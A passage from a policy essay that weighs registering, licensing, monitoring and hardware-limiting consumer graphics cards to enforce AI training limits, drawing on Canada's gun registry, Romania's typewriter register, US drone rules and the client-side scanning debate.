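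| The owner moves abroad | The owner tells the office, which closes the record | The owner forgets, and people moving in the other direction bring unregistered cards |
| The card reaches the end of its life | A recycler confirms that it has destroyed the card | The card stays in a drawer and the record stays open |

The office would do better to register graphics cards than whole computers. Many gamers build their own PCs from parts, so the finished machines often have no serial number and no manufacturer to report them. Owners also replace parts, so a record of a whole PC would be out of date as soon as its graphics card moved to another PC. But if only cards were registered, somebody could put two 3,000-TPP cards in one PC and exceed the limit without owning a registrable card.

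The licence is harder to design than the register. Canada screens gun owners for signs that they could be dangerous and requires them to take a safety course or pass its tests. The grounds for barring someone from owning a graphics card are much less clear. A conviction for computer crime might be relevant, but most people who could train a dangerous model have probably never committed such a crime. Without good criteria, the office would either approve nearly everyone, making the licence an expensive form of registration, or refuse people for poor reasons.

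After a licence was withdrawn, police would still have to collect the graphics card from the owner's house, and Canada's experience with guns suggests that they might not. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) found that the agency running the country's gun register had no formal process for checking what police did after it revoked a registration.

### How many records the office would need

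People around the world buy roughly 40 million desktop graphics cards and 250 million PCs a year. If a quarter of the cards go to the United States and each lasts five years, Americans buy 10 million a year and have 50 million in use. The table shows what different limits would mean for the first year of an American register, using these rough assumptions:

- The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, the main gaming cards above 4,800 TPP, make up 2% of the cards in use and 2% of new sales.
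- A quarter of the cards in use and half of new ones exceed 1,600 TPP, which is slightly less than a V100, the older data-centre chip that Puri found sufficient for many fraud and propaganda campaigns.
- One card in ten changes hands each year.
- The office spends $2 on an automatic report from a shop and $15 on a form from an owner. One record in ten has a problem that takes another $50 of a clerk's time.

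| Limit | Already owned | Sold new | Resold | First-year records | Cost | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,840 TPP (one H100) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 4,800 TPP | 1 million | 200,000 | 100,000 | 1.3 million | $23 million | $18 |
| 1,600 TPP | 12.5 million | 5 million | 1.25 million | 18.8 million | $310 million | $17 |
| Every desktop graphics card | 50 million | 10 million | 5 million | 65 million | $1.2 billion | $18 |

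If the limit were set at the speed of an H100, the office would have nothing to register unless it also counted PCs with several cards, because no single gaming card is that fast. Lowering the limit from 4,800 to 1,600 TPP (total processing performance) would multiply the first year's work by 14. This is a serious problem because the limit has to fall as algorithms improve.

These totals exclude software, the time owners spend on forms, and the cost of any licence. Including gaming laptops would raise every total except perhaps the first, and covering all PCs would make the totals several times larger still.

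The register would also fill up with outdated records if owners did not report scrapping their machines. If a register of every desktop card started with the 50 million in use and added 10 million a year, it would have 150 million records after ten years, two-thirds of them for cards that nobody used any more.

### Cards that people already own

At each of the lower limits, at least two-thirds of the first-year records would be for cards that people bought before the law. Shops have records of some of these buyers, but the office would depend mostly on owners to register their cards themselves. If nine in ten did so, 100,000 cards above 4,800 TPP would remain unregistered. The limit in the treaty drafts is 16 H100s, and a person could match their training speed with 76 RTX 5090s.

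Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, consider the cards already in people's homes a strong reason to leave consumer cards alone. They expect a government could hardly recall them. Restrictions on new cards would therefore do little to stop a malicious user, who could use an old one, and police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with that person anyway.

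This argument is good for the first few years but weaker over a longer period, because most people replace their cards, and a register of new sales alone would eventually cover most of those in use. Old cards would still pose a risk in the meantime, though, because better algorithms would let them do more each year.

Data centres are much easier to register than home computers. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records and expect very high coverage, because a few companies own most of the chips. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give each country 120 days to submit a register of its large clusters and require updates at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and how they are connected. This is reasonable for a company with full-time staff looking after its chips. For a million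 home cards, it would mean four million confirmations a year, nearly all for cards that were still in the same PC.

Somebody would also have to check what owners report. Aarne and Petrie suggest random visits to confirm that registered owners still have their chips. If officials checked 1% of a million cards kept in homes each year, they would have to enter about 10,000 homes, which raises constitutional questions that do not arise in the same way for a data centre.

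### Checking a sample of sales

Aarne and Petrie offer a cheaper way to look for bulk buying. If necessary, officials could ask distributors to document that a random sample of their cards had gone to ordinary consumers. The chance that the sample includes at least one card from a secret stockpile is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of sales checked)^(number of cards in the stockpile)

| Cards in the stockpile | One sale in 1,000 checked | One sale in 100 checked |
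|---|---|---|
| 76 (about 16 H100s) | 7% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 25,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last row shows the number of RTX 5090s that could, at best, train a model with a hundredth of the compute used for today's frontier models. With 200,000 sales a year above 4,800 TPP, checking one in 100 would mean 2,000 checks a year, compared with 1.3 million records for a full register in its first year.

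The formula assumes that every check on a stockpiled card exposes the buyer. A careful stockpiler could avoid exposure by paying hundreds of people to buy one card each, or by buying second-hand, but both methods would also get past many registers. A full register would still be better at finding small stockpiles bought under one name. For large stockpiles, sampling seems to provide most of the benefit at a tiny fraction of the cost, and the government would never contact most buyers.

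### Canada's long-gun register

Canada tried to register millions of guns that people already had at home. A 1995 law required gun owners to get a licence by January 2001 and to register every gun, including ordinary rifles and shotguns, by January 2003. By March 2009 the register contained about 7.4 million guns, 6.7 million of them in the least restricted class, according to the *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010) by the RCMP, the federal police force that took over the programme in 2006. Nearly two million people held licences.

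In 1995 the government told Parliament to expect the programme to have a net cost of C$2 million, according to Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada's *The long-gun registry* (2006), a news release from a later government that wanted to abolish the register. The net cost had reached C$946 million by March 2005. Part of the overrun came from a second computer system. Work on it began before the legislation and regulations were ready, and its expected cost rose to at least C$90 million, about a third of it due to delays. The same could easily happen with a register of graphics cards, since its limit might change every year. With the limit at 4,800 TPP, a system that expensive would cost more than all the first-year paperwork in the table.

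Once the register existed, it was fairly cheap to maintain. The RCMP planned to spend C$22.3 million on registration in 2008–09, or about C$3 per gun, out of C$86.5 million for the whole programme. Much of the rest was for licensing and related work. Scrapping the long-gun part would have saved only C$1.6–4 million a year, according to an RCMP-commissioned study that Maclean's reported in *Savings would fall between $1.6 million and $4-million*. The saving, at most 60 cents per long gun, was presumably small because the office would still have needed its staff and computers for handguns. A country that wanted to control graphics cards should therefore expect to spend much more on building the system and vetting people than on storing serial numbers.

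Canada's gun registration records were often wrong. To encourage registration before the deadline, officials accepted incomplete descriptions and did not inspect the guns. They planned to correct the records when guns changed hands. After October 2004, checks on almost 142,000 guns that had never been verified led to corrections of the make in 12% of cases and the serial number in 3%. Only 0.1% were in the wrong legal class. The Auditor General also found that 23% of notices revoking a registration came back as undeliverable. A register of graphics cards should have fewer description errors, because software can read a card's model automatically, but addresses would still go out of date when owners moved.

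The agency estimated that almost 90% of gun owners had complied with the licensing rules in 2003–04, then stopped publishing an estimate because its information was getting old. Later, the government repeatedly offered amnesties while it tried to end long-gun registration. The RCMP found that many people came to believe they no longer had to register or license their guns.

People still disagree about how useful the register was. The RCMP valued it for tracing guns found at crime scenes, which would otherwise have meant searching thousands of shop records by hand. A critic told a parliamentary committee that in 97% of their checks police wanted information about the owner rather than the gun (openparliament.ca). That is an argument for keeping licences rather than the register, but the other 3% could still have been important, because tracing one gun can solve a serious crime. The Auditor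 General found that the agency had not shown how its work reduced deaths or injuries, though its evaluators said it was too early to tell.

Canada's Parliament ended long-gun registration in April 2012. The RCMP then destroyed most of the roughly 7.5 million electronic records, keeping those for public agencies and for Quebec, which had gone to court to get its share, according to the RCMP's *Audit of the Destruction of Electronic Records* (2013).

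The comparison with guns is useful for understanding the problems of existing stock, private sales and owners who resent the rules, but less useful for judging the benefits. Police have a reason to care about each gun owner because one gun can kill someone, whereas one graphics card matters to the treaty drafters mainly as part of a large group. Graphics cards also don't last for generations as guns do, so a government with time to wait could avoid much of Canada's trouble by registering only new cards and letting the old ones wear out.

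### Romania's typewriters

Romania's register of typewriters and duplicating machines is the closest precedent for controlling a household machine because of the information people could produce with it. A July 1950 decree required owners to register them with the police, according to the CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950* (1950). Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (April 1983) reported new restrictions on using typewriters and copying machines.

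In practice, the typewriter rules worked like a licence. Owners had to register every year and explain why they needed a typewriter, and people could not buy one in shops, according to the Associated Press's *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014).

The register was meant to suppress samizdat, banned writing that people copied and passed from reader to reader. Samizdat never became as common in Romania as in the Soviet Union, Poland or Hungary, but it did not disappear, according to Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016). For example, the philosophy teacher Ernő Borbély formed a group around three people and distributed texts from Hungary, Austria and France. The register was probably only part of the reason samizdat stayed rare, because Romania also had an exceptionally repressive secret police with informers and telephone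 taps. There are no reliable figures for the cost of the register or the share of owners who complied.

A register suits typewriters better than graphics cards because the letters on each typewriter wear slightly differently. Police with a sample of a machine's type could sometimes match an illegal leaflet to it and then look up the owner. A trained AI model has no comparable mark to show which graphics card produced it. The aims also differ, since Romania wanted to stop people criticising the government and the treaty drafters want to prevent a catastrophe. But a register of fast graphics cards would still be very useful to a government that wanted to know who could run an uncensored AI model at home.

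### American drones

In December 2015, the United States began registering small drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Registration costs $5 and lasts three years, and a single registration covers all the drones an owner flies for fun. A similar rule for computers, with one registration per owner, would mean much less paperwork for people with several graphics cards, but the registration office would know less about how much computing power each person had.

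A federal court struck down the drone register for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December. By late 2024 it contained roughly 800,000 drones. No one knows how many drones are unregistered, so there is no reliable compliance rate. Manufacturers responded to the weight limit by selling camera drones that weigh 249 grams, much as Nvidia designed the RTX 4090 D to fall just below the export limit.

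A drone's registration number is useful if the drone crashes, but police on the ground cannot read it during flight. The government therefore added a rule called Remote ID, which it has enforced since March 2024. Most registered drones must broadcast an identity number, their position and the location of the operator or take-off point. Anyone can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to a name.

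Remote ID suggests that a computer register alone might not be enough, because the government had to add a signal from the drone before officials could connect a flight with an owner. Remote ID is also a fairly mild form of monitoring, since drones fly in public airspace, where other people could see them anyway, and officials mostly need to know their position. Officials would learn much less from a computer's position, because it can train a model or run a game in the same place.

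### What the records could show

A register could help the authorities notice that one person had bought 76 fast cards, or that a small company with no obvious need for them had bought 1,000. If police already suspected someone of organising an illegal training run, they could also use the register to look up that person's cards and find out who had sold them. A licence requirement would also let prosecutors charge someone with owning an unlicensed card without having to prove what the card had computed.

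Companies that rent out computing power can know much more about who uses it and how much. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that these companies verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts, as banks do with account holders. The companies already record chip-hours for billing, which they can convert into a total number of operations. Egan and Heim point out that they can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller can neither take back nor control chips it has exported.

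Like the exporter, a shop that sells a graphics card can record the buyer's name and the card's serial number, but it can't measure how the card is used afterwards. The register therefore wouldn't show whether a buyer played games on the card or lent it to an illegal training run every night.

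## Why a licence leads to monitoring of use

A government that licensed graphics cards to prevent illegal AI training would still not know what people did with them. The argument that it must therefore monitor the cards has four steps:

1. Games, video editing, scientific simulation and AI training use the same arithmetic, so one card can do all of them.
2. A record of who owns a card does not reveal which of them the owner is doing.
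3. An owner can do a long training run in pieces, so a look at the card on one day reveals little about the whole job.
4. To enforce a limit on training, somebody therefore has to keep a count of the computation on each device over months or years.

Training an AI model and running a game involve the same arithmetic, but they use a graphics card differently. Training keeps the card busy for days and repeatedly adjusts the same large set of weights, while a game sends images to a screen and runs only while someone is playing. A register could not show which job a card was doing, but software often could if the owner did nothing to disguise it.

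People can split a training run across several sessions or computers. Developers routinely save half-trained weights in a file called a checkpoint so that they can resume after a crash. A hobbyist could play games every evening and train every night, or take the checkpoint to a friend's house on a memory stick and continue there. Splitting the run doesn't reduce the total computation, so it helps only people who can wait.

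The need for a constant count is easier to dispute. Canada licensed gun owners without recording every shot, because a shooting usually leaves a victim and a bullet for the police to find. A government could treat graphics cards the same way. Police would search only suspects' computers, with a warrant, and use the checkpoints on disk as evidence. But training a model doesn't hurt anyone, so police might have no reason to suspect the owner until somebody used the finished model, which could be too late.

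If home computers are too slow to do what the rule forbids, no one needs to monitor their use. A licence therefore leads to monitoring only if home computers are fast enough to break the rule and the government wants to catch offenders before they use the model.

### What a home monitor would find

Suppose an RTX 5090 trains day and night at 40% of its 210 TFLOP/s, which is rather optimistic for a home PC. Reaching the treaty drafts' reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP would take:

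10^22 ÷ (2.1 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.2 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 3.8 years

The table compares the present limits with limits a hundred times lower.

| Rule in the treaty drafts | Present limit | Time on one card | Limit divided by 100 | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report required before the run | 10^22 FLOP | 3.8 years | 10^20 FLOP | 14 days |
| Ban on further training of a finished model | 10^23 FLOP | 38 years | 10^21 FLOP | 4.5 months |
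| Ban on all training | 10^24 FLOP | 377 years | 10^22 FLOP | 3.8 years |

At the present limits, a monitor in every home would find almost nothing. Only people with several cards could reach even the reporting threshold in a reasonable time. It would take 11 months with four cards, or 18 days with 76 cards, which are roughly as fast as 16 H100s. Those 76 cards would take five years to reach the threshold at which all training is banned.

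If the reporting threshold fell a hundredfold, an ordinary owner of one fast card could reach it in two weeks. If it fell to a third of its previous value each year, this would take a little over four years, and by then a new card could probably reach it within a week. Most hobby projects would still be legal without a report. Training a model with a billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or two hours on the original card, which is less than a hundredth of the lowered threshold. But the monitor would have to count these projects too, in case they were parts of something larger.

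Counting operations would not catch somebody who runs a dangerous model that others have trained. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it writes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens from a model with 27 billion weights takes about 5 × 10^13 operations. The card could do that arithmetic in less than a second, although the speed of its memory makes the answer slower in practice. The monitor would have to recognise the model, perhaps by comparing its weights with a list of banned ones, and an owner could defeat a simple comparison by altering the weights slightly. Scher and colleagues expect controls on running models to be more invasive than controls on training, which is one reason they want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model.

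### What the monitor would have to do

Counting operations is probably the easiest part of monitoring use. The counter would have to be in the graphics card, because an owner can replace the operating system or move the card to another PC. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts the higher of the actual number of operations and the 16-bit equivalent, so a developer could not lower the total by changing the number format.

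A plain count of everything the card did would work at the present limits but not at much lower ones. Take somebody who plays games for three hours a day, with the card averaging 40% of its 105 TFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

3 × 3,600 × 365 × 0.4 × 1.05 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 operations a year

The player would exceed a limit of 10^20 in about seven months without training anything, and a limit of 10^22 in about 60 years.

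The monitor would therefore have to classify the workload as well as measure it. The draft treaty defines training as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, such as its weights, by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Software could look for training from outside the program, using patterns of calculation and memory use, or it could inspect the program and its data. Monitoring from outside reveals less about the owner but is easier to fool, for instance by mixing in useless calculations. Inspection would be more reliable but would give the monitor access to whatever the owner was working on.

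The monitor would also have to work out which training sessions belonged together. Fifty nights of training could produce fifty small models, all legal, or one large model over the limit. If the owner had pooled the card with other people's, the monitor would need information from their machines as well.

Once the total passed the limit, the monitor could report the owner or stop the job. A report would give officials information about somebody who may be innocent, and a mistaken block could ruin a scientist's simulation. A chip that stopped the job without reporting it would be more private, but it would still have to classify the job correctly.

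The monitor has to work on a machine that belongs to the person being monitored. The owner can open the case, study the monitor for months and publish a way around it. Scher and colleagues point out that owners of AI chips could defeat some remote checks by refusing to update the firmware, the software built into the chip. Cards that people bought before the law took effect would have no monitor.

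Some computers never connect to the internet, and how long they could safely stay offline depends on the size at which a run must be reported. If the limit were 10^22 FLOP, one RTX 5090 could do only about a quarter of a reportable run in a year, so an annual check would be enough. If it were 10^20 FLOP, the card would have to connect more than once a fortnight or stop doing heavy work. If a government made these checks compulsory, it would be switching off legal computers because their owners had poor connections or wanted to keep their work private.

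### How inspectors would check a data centre

Researchers have developed much more detailed plans for monitoring data centres, which work like a financial audit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking the jobs an operator declares and checking that no chips are doing undeclared work. To check a declared job, inspectors can repeat part of it on computers they trust and compare the results. To look for undeclared work, they can estimate from the site's power use how much computing the chips did, then subtract the amount used by the declared jobs. A large remainder would suggest that the operator had not declared all its jobs.

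The draft treaty would combine these checks with permanent inspectors and cameras, and would require operators to turn off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Most of these measures would work badly in a home.

| Method | In a data centre | In a home |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | One team can watch thousands of chips | Each visit covers one or two chips and intrudes on a household |
| Tamper-proof cameras | Show whether anyone has moved or altered the chips | Would film the family |
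| Power readings | Help inspectors estimate how much work the chips did | Combine the PC with the cooker and heating, and may look similar for a game and a training run |
| Network taps | Record the data that chips send each other | Find nothing if there is only one card |
| Rerunning declared jobs | The operator keeps the code and data | The owner would have to record what the PC did and hand over private files |
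| Whistleblowers and interviews | A large site has employees who may talk | The only witnesses may be relatives |

Power readings are a partial exception. An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, so 76 of them would draw about 44 kilowatts, as much as 29 portable heaters. An electricity company could notice that load in a house, but it could not pick out one or two cards, which matters if the limits fall far enough to cover so few.

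Homes differ from data centres partly in number. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and examined which controls would fail first as violations required less hardware. They expect inspectors to keep control of chips inside known facilities, if necessary by cutting the power to a whole building, but they expect finding hidden chips to become unmanageable much sooner. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

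Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis, but GPUs in homes would pose an extreme version of the same problem. They report that even for AI chips, Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the company that owned them, and had located the buildings for just 15%. A government that had registered every home GPU would have an address for each one, but it would still have millions of places to inspect and no central way to switch the GPUs off.

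The methods are also unfinished in data centres. Baker and colleagues think governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, but expect people to find ways round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. A home monitor would have to solve many of the same problems without raising the price of a graphics card beyond what people would pay.

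### False alarms

Even a very accurate monitor would mostly flag innocent people, because so few owners would be training illegal models. Suppose that 500 million machines have monitors, that one innocent machine in 10,000 triggers a false alarm each year, and that there are 100 real offenders. If the monitors catch all 100:

false alarms = 500,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50,000

share of flags that are right = 100 ÷ (50,000 + 100) ≈ 0.2%

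The monitor would flag 500 innocent people for every offender. If each case took ten hours to investigate, the false alarms would occupy about 280 investigators full-time, and an investigation might well involve searching somebody's home or taking away their computer. The next table shows how accurate the monitor would have to be for a flag to be useful evidence of an offence.

| Innocent machines flagged each year | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
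|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 500 | 17% |
| 1 in 5 million | 100 | 50% |

These shares are upper limits, because a real monitor would miss some offenders. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more offenders, particularly those who disguised training as something else.

Monitoring fewer machines would produce fewer false alarms, which is a good reason to keep any monitoring narrow. If only a million very fast cards had monitors, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms. If all 100 offenders owned such cards, half the flags could be correct. But a compute threshold low enough to make home monitoring useful would also cover many more machines.

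### Scanning files on people's own devices

Nobody monitors home computers for AI training, but companies and governments have argued for years about software that would search people's devices for images of child sexual abuse. Many online services already search files on their servers, but they cannot search end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Under a proposal called client-side scanning, software would search files on the phone or computer before they are encrypted.

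Apple proposed the best-known design in August 2021, for photos being uploaded to iCloud. As Apple (2021) described it, the device would turn each photo into a short code that resizing or cropping would not change, then compare it with an encrypted list of codes for known child abuse images. A code could go on the list only if child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple would learn nothing about an account until it had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at small copies of the matching photos before reporting anyone.

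This design was very good at avoiding false alarms. In Apple's test on 100 million innocent photos, only three matched the list by mistake. To be safe, Apple assumed an error rate of one in a million and chose the threshold of 30 matches so that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion. Someone with a million photos would have one false match on average, so 30 would be extremely unlikely if the mistakes were independent. Across 500 million accounts, Apple could expect no false alarms.

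A monitor for AI training could not easily copy Apple's method, because Apple was looking for known pictures and most illegal training runs would be new. Waiting for 30 flags would not help much either, because the mistakes would not be independent. A weather simulation mistaken for training once would probably be mistaken for it again each time it ran.

Despite the system's accuracy, Apple paused its plan to scan iCloud photos for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in September 2021 after criticism from experts and civil society groups, according to CADE's *Apple will not scan iCloud photos for CSAM*. It dropped the plan in December 2022. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) reported that Apple later told a child-safety group it had found no practical way to scan photos without endangering users' security and privacy. Apple was worried that scanning could give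 data thieves new ways to reach users' data and could lead to demands to search other kinds of content, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023).

Fourteen security researchers had made similar objections in October 2021, in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They called client-side scanning bulk interception because it would search everyone's files without a warrant or suspicion. They argued that only a policy decision would limit the search to abuse images, and that governments or copyright owners would soon want to add other material. They also warned that people could attack the system through those who run it. French and Dutch police had done something like this to Encrochat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers, by taking over its update server and sending users an altered version of the app.

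These objections would apply less to a compute monitor that reported only one total a year. The total would reveal much less than a search of somebody's photos, and a government could do little else with it. But a total is useful only while the limits are high. A monitor that inspected programs and data would face nearly all the same objections, including pressure to look for other things, such as pirated games.

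Abelson and colleagues also describe how too many reports can hide the serious ones. Facebook alone had reported more than 20 million suspected cases of abuse material in the United States in a year, and there were no proper statistics on what happened to them. Abelson and colleagues expect officials to miss most of the serious cases if they set the bar high enough to keep the numbers manageable.

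### The European Union's long argument over scanning

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan for abuse material. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the talks between national governments, proposed dropping compulsory scanning altogether, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*.

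A separate temporary law had let services scan messages voluntarily since 2021. It expired in April 2026, after Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306. Governments brought it back in July, until April 2028, but the new version does not allow client-side scanning, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

In early December 2026, negotiators were working on the permanent law and hoped to finish on 8 December. They had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that governments want to let services scan all their users, while Parliament wants compulsory scanning of suspects only. A leaked proposal from Ireland, which now chairs the governments' side, would remove the explicit protection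 for encrypted messages. Germany's bar association warned that this could let client-side scanning back in, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. More than 600 scientists told the negotiators in a letter that the detection methods were too unreliable.

Supporters of scanning think the delay is putting children at risk. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of known abuse images, has asked the Irish government to get an agreement promptly. The charity says matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use.

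After more than four years, the EU has not agreed to require anyone's phone to search for images that almost everyone wants to stop. Compulsory monitoring for AI training would probably face at least as much opposition, since far fewer people agree about the danger. Parliament's position suggests a milder option, in which a court could order monitoring of a particular suspect's computer. Millions of innocent people would then not be monitored, but police would need some other reason to suspect the owner.

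### Whether homes would need monitoring at all

Most people who want limits on AI hardware do not want monitoring in homes, and Scher and colleagues object to it on both moral and practical grounds. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so that their rules would apply to the most advanced AI without intruding on smaller users.

The 377 years in the table suggest that this is a good answer at present, but the answer depends on how much hardware a dangerous model needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists, as a question for further research, which computers governments would have to monitor during a halt.

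A former adviser to the American government on AI chip export controls spent many months looking for a technical way to stop only the most dangerous uses of AI chips while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly everyone else, and concluded that there was probably none. Shavit had hoped to find such a method for data centres. The adviser also rejects the common comparison with uranium. A government can control uranium at the power station without caring what people do with the electricity, whereas people use the chip itself for many different purposes.

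The adviser is only one expert and may have missed a method that exists, and still considers some export controls and customer checks justifiable. But the search was for a method for AI chips, which are mostly held by companies with staff, records and a reputation to protect. In a home, the same method would also have to withstand tampering by an owner who could take the computer apart.

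## Controls built into the chip

A graphics card could enforce a limit on AI training without reporting its owner's activity to anyone. The manufacturer could design the chip to slow down when a licence runs out, run only approved programs, or perform badly at the arithmetic that training needs. Parts of this technology are already in phones, consoles and data centres, but it is much less certain that the technology would work on a card that its owner can take apart.

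### A licence that the chip checks

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a digital licence that works rather like prepaid credit on a phone. The chip itself reads the licence:

1. The issuer, perhaps a government agency or the manufacturer, writes a short file with the chip's identity number, the licence's own number and the amount of work it allows. The issuer signs the file with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has.
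2. The owner loads the file, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key that the manufacturer stored in unalterable memory. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so owners cannot write their own licences.
3. The chip checks that the file contains its own identity number, so one licence cannot unlock a thousand cards. It also rejects old licence numbers, so nobody can use a licence twice.
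4. A meter counts the chip's work and subtracts it from the allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one version in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. An RTX 5090 would then do about 1 TFLOP/s of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, less than the original PlayStation 4 from 2013. The owner could still write letters and watch films, but could not play many recent games.

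Much of this technology is already familiar. Secure boot, a common feature on PCs, checks the signature on a computer's built-in software and stops the machine from starting if the signature is wrong. Intel has sold licences, under the name Intel On Demand, that unlock extra functions in chips customers already own. Those customers were mostly businesses that wanted a working product and support, whereas a licence meant to stop illegal training has to work against people who would gain by breaking it.

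The card would not need an internet connection. An owner could download the licence on another computer and transfer it on a memory stick, and an organisation with an isolated network could run its own licence server on that network. A licence for a fixed number of operations needs only a counter that cannot run backwards. If the licence expires on a set date, the chip also needs a clock that the owner cannot reset.

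How much the licence intrudes on the owner depends on what the meter counts. O'Gara and colleagues list options including arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, data sent to other chips, electricity and clock cycles. Clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work, are relatively easy to count and hard to falsify, but games use them too. A licence based on them in effect allows a certain number of hours of use.

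A daily limit on heavy use might be enough for a while. If every RTX 5090 came with a free licence for four hours of heavy use a day, most gamers would rarely notice, but somebody who wanted to train a model day and night would be limited to a sixth of the time. On one card, reaching 10^22 FLOP would take about 23 years instead of 3.8, and reaching 10^20 FLOP would take 12 weeks instead of two. The chip would not have to identify what any program was for. However, scientists and film-makers, whose cards often work for days without a break, would have to ask for a larger allowance and explain why they needed it. Six people could also make up for the lost time by pooling their cards.

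### Running only approved programs

Signed code is software that carries an approver's cryptographic signature, which a locked device checks before running the software. In a 2026 online debate about whether a long halt to AI would require mass surveillance, one participant suggested that AI chips costing more than about $1,000 should run only signed code. The participant did not think this would change anyone's life much, since phones and game consoles already have such locks.

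A critic replied that no law requires those locks and that anyone who dislikes them can buy an open machine. The critic would find the proposal less intrusive if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chip makers had to comply. A PC owner could then still write and run almost any program on the CPU. The restriction would hurt people who experiment with graphics, science or AI, because a CPU is much too slow for much of that work.

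A practical problem with the price limit is that shortages raise card prices. The RTX 5090's price roughly tripled during the recent shortage, and a much milder one could push an $800 card over the $1,000 limit.

It is also harder to decide what to sign on a graphics card than on a console. A console maker approves a limited number of finished games. A graphics card runs small programs written by game developers, researchers and students, who may change them dozens of times a day. The approver would have three main choices:

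- It could sign only the driver, the software that connects the card to the rest of the PC. This would be easy but would achieve little, because today's drivers let people run almost any program.
- It could sign every program. This would give it real control, but a student would need permission to test each version of a homework exercise.
- It could sign popular tools, such as game engines and AI software, after the developers had built limits into them. This seems the most workable, but a tool flexible enough for research may also be flexible enough to train a forbidden model.

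Console makers deal with a similar problem by supplying special machines to approved developers. A government could do the same with graphics cards, but it would struggle, as a licensing office would, to decide which hobbyists to trust.

### Graphics cards that are bad at training

Plan A's remedy of redesigning consumer chips depends on making a chip that is good at games but useless for training AI. None of the 20 controls rated in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is a chip of this kind. Such a chip would be difficult to make because games calculate where each corner of an object should appear on the screen with the same arithmetic used to train AI, and many recent games also run small AI models to sharpen the picture or add frames.

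Manufacturers could still limit some features that matter more for training than for games. The table applies three such limits to the RTX 5090.

| Limit | Effect on AI | What owners would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Links between chips cut to 1 gigabyte a second | Slows groups of cards in one building, but a 200-megabit home connection is already 40 times slower | Almost nothing in games, but some speed in scientific and film work on several cards |
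| Memory cut from 32 GB to 8 GB | One card can train a model with about 500 million weights instead of 2 billion, and a 15 GB model no longer fits | Detailed textures, large video projects and the best chatbots that run at home |
| Tensor cores removed | Cuts training speed on paper from 210 to 105 TFLOP/s | Sharper pictures and extra frames in games, and fast AI tools for editing photos |

The limit on links comes from an idea that the US Bureau of Industry and Security once requested comments on, under which chips could exchange data quickly only within an approved group. The limit would do little against a pool like the one that trained Pluralis-8B over the internet. Someone with a basement full of cards might lose only about a third of their speed by using similar methods.

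Removing the tensor cores would have a limited effect, because the card would keep the 105 TFLOP/s of ordinary arithmetic that it needs for graphics. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, better algorithms would make up for the lost half of the card's compute in under eight months. Nvidia already seems to use a mild limit of this kind, since the RTX 5090's tensor cores run at half speed when they keep running totals in 32 bits, which affects training much more than games.

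The limits would work better together, because a card with little memory has to share a large model with other cards, and slow links between the cards slow down training. A manufacturer could probably make home training several times more costly this way, which would help a government that wanted a few more years. The manufacturer could not prevent home training entirely without ruining the card for games.

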